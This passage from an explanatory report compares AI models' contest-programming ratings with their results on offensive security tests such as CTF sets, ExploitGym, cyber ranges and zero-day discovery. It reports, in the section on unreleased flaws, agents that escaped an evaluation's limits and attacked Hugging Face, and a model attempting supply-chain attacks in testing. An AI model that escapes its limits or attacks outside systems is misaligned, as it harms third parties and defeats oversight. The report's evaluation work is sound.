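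Competitive programming and security research also share an interest in worst-case inputs. Many contest programs compare pieces of text by their hashes, short numbers calculated from the text. If an opponent can construct two different texts with the same hash, the program will treat them as equal. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that constructs such pairs in two ways. For a common type of hash, it uses lattice reduction, a technique that cryptographers also use to attack some encryption schemes. For other types, it generates random texts until two have the same hash. With a billion possible hash values, about 37,000 random texts give an even chance of a match. Security researchers have used deliberate hash collisions to severely slow web servers.

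Exploit writers often reason backwards from the state they want. To make a program run their instructions, they ask which address they would have to change, then which write could change it, then which input could cause that write. Contestants do something similar when a problem asks for a sequence of moves that ends in a given arrangement, but they are told which moves are permitted, while exploit writers have to discover them.

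### Mathematics and broken cryptography

The strongest evidence that mathematical ability can matter for security comes from cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing bugs in the code would not remove them. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Still, both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

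The companies didn't name the affected schemes or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much the models did without human help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) documents in more detail two earlier attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affects any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

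Number theory is common in contests, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* assigned 13% of its problems to it. But a contest setter has already solved the problem and expects others to solve it within hours. Nobody knows in advance whether an attack on a cipher exists, so finding one is closer to mathematical research. The discoveries show that a model can contribute to security without being good at memory layouts or networks, but not that a model rated 3400 would be better at cryptography than one rated 3000.

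Checking such results can also be harder than judging a contest program. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. A small speed-up like the one for AES is much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to check that the theorem matches the intended claim.

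### Hacking other contestants' programs

A contestant in a standard Codeforces round can hack a rival's program only after locking their own solution to the same problem, which they can then no longer change. A successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50, so a hack is worth trying only if its chance of success is above one in three.

Shi and colleagues list three conditions for a successful hack. The input must obey the problem's rules, the reference solution must handle it correctly, and the target program must fail. The first condition rules out a large part of security, because attackers can send any input they like and many vulnerabilities exist because a program never checks whether its input is legal. For example, a message that stated a false length triggered Heartbleed, and a contest judge would have rejected that message as invalid. The third condition is also weaker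 than what an attacker needs, since a wrong answer is enough for a hack.

Even so, hacking tests whether a model can find a subtle mistake in someone else's code. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gave models 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces contests. For each one, the model had to write code that printed a legal input on which the program gave a wrong answer. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini on high effort, succeeded on less than 10% of them with any of the main methods. On programs that had passed all the original tests before a person hacked them, the two best models had a success rate of only about 4%.

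Sinha and colleagues contrasted this with an estimate that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems. The two figures are not fully comparable. The researchers calculated the solving rate from the model's rating instead of measuring it, and they had removed programs that random tests could break, which made hacking harder without making solving harder. A more informative result is that showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its hacking success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so inability to solve the problem was evidently not the main obstacle. Success also showed no clear relation to the problem's rating.

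Newer models do far better. Deng and colleagues used a set of 1,046 programs from Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*. Each had passed the standard tests of another contest site before one of its users found an input that broke it. The models had one attempt per program:

| Model | Broken without tools | Broken with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.9% | 31.5% |
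| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.1% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | not reported |

The programs come from different sites, so the rise from about 4% to 77% is only a rough measure of progress, but it is probably too large for the choice of programs to explain all of it. GPT-5.5 also broke 92% of the incorrect programs for the harder 2026 problems in Deng and colleagues' own test, and those problems are less likely to have been in its training data.

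DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a contest rating of 3206 at maximum effort, yet broke about half as many programs as GPT-5.5. The effort settings may differ, and V4-Pro might improve with tools as much as V4-Flash did. But the result suggests that a model can be excellent at writing solutions and much worse at finding mistakes in other people's.

Sinha and colleagues also found something like a planted backdoor in 21 submissions. In each, the programmer had added code that gave a wrong answer only if the input contained one particular, unlikely number. The researchers suspected this was bait for hackers, who would earn points for finding it. A human expert removed these programs from the test because the trick was obvious to anyone who read the code.

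### Case work and interactive problems

The 2025 results from *LiveCodeBench Pro* help explain why early models were poor at finding mistakes. The benchmark's team of olympiad medalists divided problems into three groups. Knowledge-heavy problems reward familiar techniques and long, standard code. Logic-heavy problems need careful, step-by-step derivation. Observation-heavy problems have short solutions that depend on noticing something unusual. Models did well on the first two groups. Their weak topics, such as game theory and case work, were in the third, and only o4-mini-high reached a rating of 1500 on case work.

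The medalists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar skill. The model's mistakes were mostly in its ideas, and it was relatively strong at writing the code. This profile is poorly suited to security, where the code already exists and the hard part is noticing what is wrong with it.

Recent direct evidence on case work is hard to find. The newer hacking results are indirect evidence of improvement, since breaking a program that has passed its tests often means finding a case that both its author and the testers missed.

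The evidence on interactive problems is better. In one such problem, a program must find the third zero in a hidden list by asking a limited number of questions about the sums of parts of the list. *LiveCodeBench Pro* had only 21 interactive problems, so its low rating for o4-mini-high on them was very uncertain. Li and colleagues tested models on 322. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31% of them on its first attempt, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 55%. On the hard ones, the success rate rose from 9% to 37%.

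These problems resemble probing an unfamiliar system, where some of the same failures would matter. About 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed programs exceeded the question limit, and another 12% broke the rules for exchanging messages. However, the model writes its program before any questions begin, and the problem statement explains exactly what each answer means. An agent attacking a network can change its approach after every reply, but it may have to work out what the reply means.

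### What a failed attempt costs

A memory checker makes it easy to test a suspected flaw, because it produces a crash report when an input makes the program access memory it shouldn't. A model with only a 1% chance of finding such an input on each independent attempt would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and the crash reports would show which attempts succeeded. In a contest, however, a system that writes 500 programs still has to choose which few to submit.

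Not every flaw gives such a clear signal. A program that shows one customer another customer's bills may never crash, and a tester has to know that the bills are private to recognize the mistake. A crash can also be harmless, or happen for a reason the model has misunderstood. Deng and colleagues trained a model to find bugs, and experts checked its explanations. Of the explanations that were wrong or empty, 10.3% still came with an input that broke the program.

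Exploit development on a private copy is similarly forgiving. Agents in Wang and colleagues' test could reset the target to a clean state whenever they needed to. On somebody else's network, a failed attempt may crash a service or set off an alarm, and the defenders may then block the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a block with probability $q$, the chance of eventually succeeding is

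$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of ending the attack, the attacker succeeds only about 17% of the time, however many attempts the budget allows. That rises to 95% if each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The 5% is only an illustration, since published measurements of how often defenders notice an AI agent's failures are hard to find.

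An attacker can avoid some of this risk by practising on a copy of the target's software, though the real system may have different settings or defences. Heartbleed was unusual because attackers could retry it even on live servers with little risk, since the requests left no trace in ordinary logs. For most attacks on live systems, a model's success rate on its first attempt matters more than its success rate over hundreds of attempts, but the opposite is often true for finding flaws in software that anyone can download.

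## How is AI hacking ability tested, and what can current models do?

Researchers test hacking ability by giving a model a target and checking whether it reaches a goal, such as recovering a secret string, running code it should not be able to run, or taking control of a simulated network. The best models of late 2026 pass most of the older tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But GPT-6 Astra failed most of the harder tasks on real, up-to-date products. Hardly any tests include defenders who respond to an attack.

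The main kinds of test differ in how much of the work they leave to the model:

| Kind of test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CTF set | a prepared system or file with a planted weakness | submitting the flag |
| Reproducing a known flaw (CyberGym) | source code and a description of the flaw | an input that triggers the flaw |
| Building an exploit (ExploitGym) | all of that, plus a triggering input | running unauthorized code |
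| Attacking a running system (ProtoArena) | addresses and a goal, but no source code | logs that show the intended effect |
| Cyber range | access to a simulated network | reaching a goal deep inside the network |
| Attacking real products (FrontierCyber) | current software or hardware and a goal | reaching the goal by any route |

### CTF sets and known flaws

CTF challenges are popular tests because they are easy to grade. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks from PicoCTF, a contest for secondary-school students.

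A set of 200 challenges from New York University (NYU) is harder. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares two earlier agents on it. EnIGMA solved 13.5% of the challenges, and D-CIPHER, which divides the work among three agents, solved 19.0%. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* describes a larger study of ten models in an extended version of D-CIPHER. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 59% of the challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%.

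Better tools explain part of this rise. The researchers gained 9.5 percentage points by moving the agents from Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, to Kali Linux with more than 100 security tools installed. That leaves roughly 30 points for newer models and other changes. Public solutions may also have helped, because the challenges come from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Milner and colleagues cite *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents solved 14.4% of the NYU challenges but only 6.3% of the challenges in live contests.

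CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built from real flaws, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score of 88.1% leaves little room for better models to score higher. Researchers have even begun to use models to reproduce flaws when building other tests. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write triggering inputs for flaws that lacked them, then checked the inputs by hand.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

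Models differ much more in their ability to exploit flaws. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours to exploit each of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. None of the other four models exploited more than 15.

Those runs had standard defences such as memory randomization switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

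| Model | Exploits without defences | Exploits that also worked with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Defences stopped most of the exploits and widened the relative gap between the two leading models. GPT-5.5 had three-quarters as many successes as Mythos Preview without defences, but less than half as many with them. GPT-5.5 did better against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where eight of its exploits still worked with defences on, compared with three of Mythos Preview's. So the best model for attacking one kind of software may not be the best for another.

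Scores have risen quickly since then. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. On the full set, that would be about 380 exploits, compared with 239 for all of Wang and colleagues' runs combined. A larger budget could explain part of the gain, but the post does not state the budget.

ExploitBench covers only Chrome's V8 engine, but it gives credit for intermediate stages, such as gaining the ability to read any part of memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. On a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%, according to noze. The drop could be because the model had seen the old flaws before, because the new ones are harder, or both. In any of these cases, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would do against new flaws.

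### Running systems and simulated networks

Miao and colleagues tested five models on the 80 systems in ProtoArena, with one run on each system. Given only a goal, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding on 12.5% of the systems, and the others scored between 8.8% and 11.3%. The best model solved ten systems and the worst solved seven, so the models' order could easily be chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the weakness but not the steps of the attack, it succeeded on 35.0%.

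Grading is strict in this test. Monitors that the agent can't access record the network traffic, fixed rules check for the required events, and a language model reviews the evidence. This model can reject a success but can't approve an attempt that failed the measured threshold.

Results from cyber ranges are far more impressive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

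AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

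| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

According to AISI, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 90% would do this about 28% of the time. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance.

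The results from ProtoArena and Zero Energy are compatible. They come from different models, and an attacker in a company network can take any route to the goal, whereas each ProtoArena task depends on a particular mismatch between programs, so an agent that never thinks of that mismatch will fail however good it is at everything else.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

FrontierCyber comes closest to real attacks. The security company Irregular gives a model a piece of current software or hardware and a goal that it can verify, such as running code on the device. Nobody has planted a flaw, so some tasks require the model to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

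| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Irregular's difficulty predictions evidently don't match how well models do, much as human problem ratings only loosely matched o3's contest results. The Elite level may be an exception, since neither model solved any challenges there.

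During these tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Irregular describes three of its discoveries:

- A memory flaw in a widely used open-source database let the model run its own code on the server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest.
- A memory flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine also let it run code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw.
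- On an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers and has withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't yet judge how original or difficult the discoveries were. They are still stronger evidence that the model can find new flaws than any benchmark score is. Gooding adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI itself reported exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems. Miao and colleagues note that security researchers had already confirmed discoveries Claude Opus 4.6 made in mature open-source projects.

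OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Safety overview*, 2026). A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with the model meeting this threshold.

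Irregular's assessment is more cautious, finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The disagreement may be partly about wording, because a network can follow good security practice, as Zero Energy does, and still be easier to attack than Irregular's Elite targets.

Models have also attacked real systems without permission. Miao and colleagues cite an August 2026 report in which OpenAI described agents that escaped the limits of an evaluation and took unauthorized actions against outside infrastructure. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. We can't estimate a success rate from one incident, but it shows that models could already do harm outside a simulation before Astra's release.

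### Measuring skill in human hours

Scores on different security tests don't share a scale. To create one, researchers use the time that human experts need for each task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, did this with ten security professionals and a method developed by METR, a non-profit that measures AI autonomy. The method has four steps:

1. Experts attempt the tasks, and the researchers record or estimate how long each one takes.
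2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the chance is 50%, called the model's time horizon.

If a task takes an expert time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, a simple form of the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with the logarithm of human time in place of a problem rating. If $b$ is 1, a task ten times as long is harder by the equivalent of 400 rating points. A time horizon is therefore the closest thing in security to a contest rating, with the advantage that it does not depend on a changing pool of rivals.

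The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens per task. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 (about 2.3-fold annual growth) and every 5.7 months since 2024 (about 4.3-fold).

AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80%. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse but can differ widely. With $b$ equal to 1, a three-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to a 45-minute horizon at 80%. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

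By that point the tasks were too easy. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both models failed too rarely for AISI to fit a curve showing where they start to fail, so it could not give either a precise time horizon. Contest ratings have the same problem when a model comes first.

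Human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Horizons from different sources can also disagree widely. Peters (2025) put the best models' horizon at six minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, reaching Lyptus's three hours would take almost five doublings, or about two years, but the models are less than a year apart. Some of the difference may be real progress, but the tasks, scaffolds and number of attempts probably account for much of it.

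### Models against people

Contests give a more direct comparison with people. Anthropic entered Claude in seven human competitions in 2025:

| Competition | Claude's result |
|---|---|
| PicoCTF | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | 30th of 161 teams, 19 of 20 challenges solved |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams, 15 of 30 challenges solved |
| PlaidCTF | no challenges solved |
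| DEF CON qualifier | no challenges solved |
| Cyber defence qualifier | 10th of 28 teams |
| Cyber defence regional | 6th of 9 teams |

Claude did well in contests for students and general enthusiasts but solved nothing in the two hardest contests. In the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days. Models in 2025 were fast on tasks they could solve and gained little from extra time. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could work on a single network for more than 40 hours and succeed, so the contest placings are a poor guide to current models.

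*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, compares people using chatbots with an AI agent on the same CTF challenges. People had up to eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technical users almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In April 2026, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

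The agent needed only simple prompts and occasional help when a process got stuck. RAND concludes that anyone who can install the program can now carry out such attacks. The model improved and was also allowed to act on its own, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic's experience suggests that letting the model act on its own matters. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher copied information into a chat window by hand, and did far better with direct access to Kali Linux.

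### Budgets, tools and refusals

Security scores depend on the compute budget at least as much as contest ratings do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. However, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

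A larger time or token budget helps some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues extended the ExploitGym time limit from two hours to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. A short limit therefore makes the models look closer in ability than they are. AISI caps most of its tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

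Tools can matter as much as a new model. Kali Linux added 9.5 points on the NYU challenges, more than the 7-point gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. But in the same study, automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered the score when the agent already had good tools. Using a strong model to plan and a weaker one to carry out the plan also worked less well than using one model for both.

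Small faults in a scaffold can ruin a run and make its score very weak evidence of security skill. During one of the defence contests, Anthropic's staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated tool for running commands. In the other, Claude could never use a server that displayed an animated aquarium at login. The animation filled its context, and the summary that replaced it left out what Claude had been trying to do.

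A model may also fail because it refuses or gives up. Wang and colleagues disabled the safety filters for their main results, but GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters stopped 88.2% of its attempts before it used any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 had 7 successes, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, largely because it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable. Its attempts cost an average of $3.40 per task, versus $21.76 for Opus 4.6.

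Refusals make it hard to rank public versions of models by skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With safeguards on, the less capable model could easily score higher. AISI avoided this problem in its Zero Energy tests by switching the safeguards off, but its results show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

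### What a recovered flag proves

An agent can find a flag without hacking anything. It might list all the readable text in a program and see the flag there, find a published solution, or remember the answer. Milner and colleagues checked for this by reconstructing 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. For each flag an agent found, they looked for an earlier step in which it had exploited the target.

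Only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags passed this check, depending on the benchmark. Requiring a demonstrated exploit lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and close to zero on one of the four benchmarks. With only six models, a few close scores can change the ranking a lot, but the result is a good reason not to read much into small differences on a CTF leaderboard.

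The models rarely recalled a flag from memory. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's written reasoning rather than in the target's output, and judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered nine. The models could still have remembered a method and carried it out, which would count as a demonstrated exploit.

ExploitGym has a related problem. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them through a different flaw from the one it was supposed to exploit. Wang and colleagues don't count these, because they want to compare agents on the same flaws. For someone worried about attacks, that rule is too strict, because an agent that gives up on one flaw and finds another that works has shown the skill an attacker needs. Some of the other flaws may already have been public, since the software was old.

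Earlier runs can also contaminate a target. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by exploiting changes that another model had left on the target. Resetting the system between runs prevents this. RAND also sees such reuse as a realistic threat, because owners don't always clean up fully after a break-in.

### Alarms and defenders

AISI's ranges before Zero Energy had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy has better protections, but still has no security team monitoring it. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore probe the network for 15 hours with no risk of defenders blocking it after a failed attempt, although many real organisations don't monitor their networks closely either.

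RAND recommends tests with people who can detect and counter an attack, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI also plans to add active defences. Claude faced live opponents in cyber defence contests, but it was the defender, so its placings are no evidence of how well it would attack against live defenders.

The most relevant published figures come from Irregular's smaller tests, which include a category for evading detection. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate in that category rose from 51% to 52%, while the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% for exploiting flaws and from 27% to 59% on long attack scenarios. Avoiding detection may be a separate skill that improves more slowly, or this small set of tasks may measure it poorly.

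## Do models with higher contest ratings do better on security tests?

Models with higher contest ratings generally do better on security tests, mainly because newer models are better at both. Among models released within a few months of each other, contest ratings are a poor guide to which model is best at hacking. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a rating of 3206 but solved only about a third of a US government set of CTF challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Google rated at 2352, solved almost half. The evidence is limited because few models have both a contest rating and a comparable security score.

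### Models that have both scores

The cleanest comparison would take all ratings from one protocol and all security scores from one evaluator, but the published tables have too few models in common. Google DeepMind lists ratings for three models: Gemini 3 Deep Think (3455), Gemini 3 Pro (2512) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2352). Google ran its rivals' models itself and left out GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's servers kept timing out. DeepSeek's table for V4 has no rating for Opus 4.6.

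Most of the comparable security scores come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In a December 2025 table, CAISI reports results on Cybench, a set of CTF challenges. CAISI (2026) later used its own harder set of 285 challenges, CTF-Archive-Diamond. The table below adds Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym results and a comparison from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Scores are only comparable within the same test.

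| Security test | Model | Contest rating and protocol | Security result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | GPT-5 | 2176, LiveCodeBench Pro | 73.5% |
| Cybench | gpt-oss | 2463, OpenAI's test, larger version, no terminal | 49.5% |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-R1 | 1442, LiveCodeBench Pro | 16.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206, DeepSeek's V4 test, ten submissions | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
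| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2352, Google's test, one attempt | 46% |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.4 | 3168, DeepSeek's V4 test | 54 exploits |
| ExploitGym | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2352, Google's test, one attempt | 15 exploits |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206, DeepSeek's V4 test, ten submissions | fewer steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1480, DeepSeek's 2025 test | more steps |

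This allows six comparisons between two models on the same security test. The higher-rated model did better in three and worse in two, both of which involved V4 Pro. The sixth, between GPT-5 and gpt-oss, depends on which GPT-5 rating we use. Codesota lists 2176 from LiveCodeBench Pro, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives 2537.

Ratings for the same model can differ by a few hundred points between protocols. DeepSeek rates Gemini 3 Pro at 2708, Google at 2512 and LiveCodeBench Pro at 2439. Those differences are too small to explain why Sonnet 4.5, rated 1480, got further through a simulated network than a model rated 3206. Sonnet 4.5 was already an outlier in DeepSeek's 2025 table, where it was 1,057 points below GPT-5 on Codeforces but ahead on command-line tasks (42.8% to 35.2%) and on fixing real software bugs (77.2% to 74.9%).

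### A rough rank correlation

Six comparisons are too few for a useful correlation, but contest pass rates can stand in for ratings. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) gives the share of problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode that each of 143 models solved. (This is an older and easier benchmark than LiveCodeBench Pro.) Six of these models also have a CTF-Archive-Diamond score, either from CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro or from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

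| Model | Contest problems solved | CTF challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.8% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.3% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.5% | 39% |

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For these six models it is 0.35. Shuffling them at random would give a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative link to a strong positive one.

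Removing one model, V4 Pro, changes the correlation substantially, to 0.8. GLM-5.2's contest score looks suspiciously low because its predecessor, GLM-5.1, solved 81.4%. But GLM-5.2 would still rank last of the six with that score, and the correlation would not change.

The correlation also depends on the security test. Five models have both a Vals AI contest score and results in CAISI's December 2025 table: GPT-5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Their contest scores have a rank correlation of 0.7 with Cybench but −0.1 with CVE-Bench, which is built from real, catalogued vulnerabilities. The main reason is that Opus 4 ranked fourth of the five on contest problems and first on CVE-Bench. Small score differences can change these correlations a lot. R1 solved 70.22% of the contest problems and Opus 4 solved 70.19%, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation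 to 0.9 for Cybench and 0.3 for CVE-Bench.

Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had stopped rising much. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, solved 83.9% of the problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6%, although Sol is much newer and can break into some current products. A test on which such different models score almost the same can't rank them by hacking ability. Scores on harder problems might be more closely related to hacking ability, but too few of the same models have results on such tests.

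### The case of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a higher contest rating than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results, and reported on May 1 that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

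| CAISI test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and lost to it on all three tests of practical computer work. The mathematics tests have between 30 and 58 problems, so V4 Pro's leads of one or two percentage points amount to about one problem or less. It is safer to conclude that the two models were about equally good at this level of mathematics, while Opus 4.6 was clearly better at the CTF challenges.

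CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used a statistical model to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set. It does not say how many challenges it ran. The standard error of a 32% score would be about 3 percentage points with all 285 challenges, but nearly 7 with a random 50.

CAISI also capped each task at a million weighted tokens, counting output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input at another 2%. A cap can hurt a model that reasons at length. On Vals AI's contest problems, V4 Pro averaged 28,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 fewer than 5,000, so the cap may explain part of the gap between them. It is a weaker explanation for V4 Pro's gap with Opus 4.6, which averaged 23,000.

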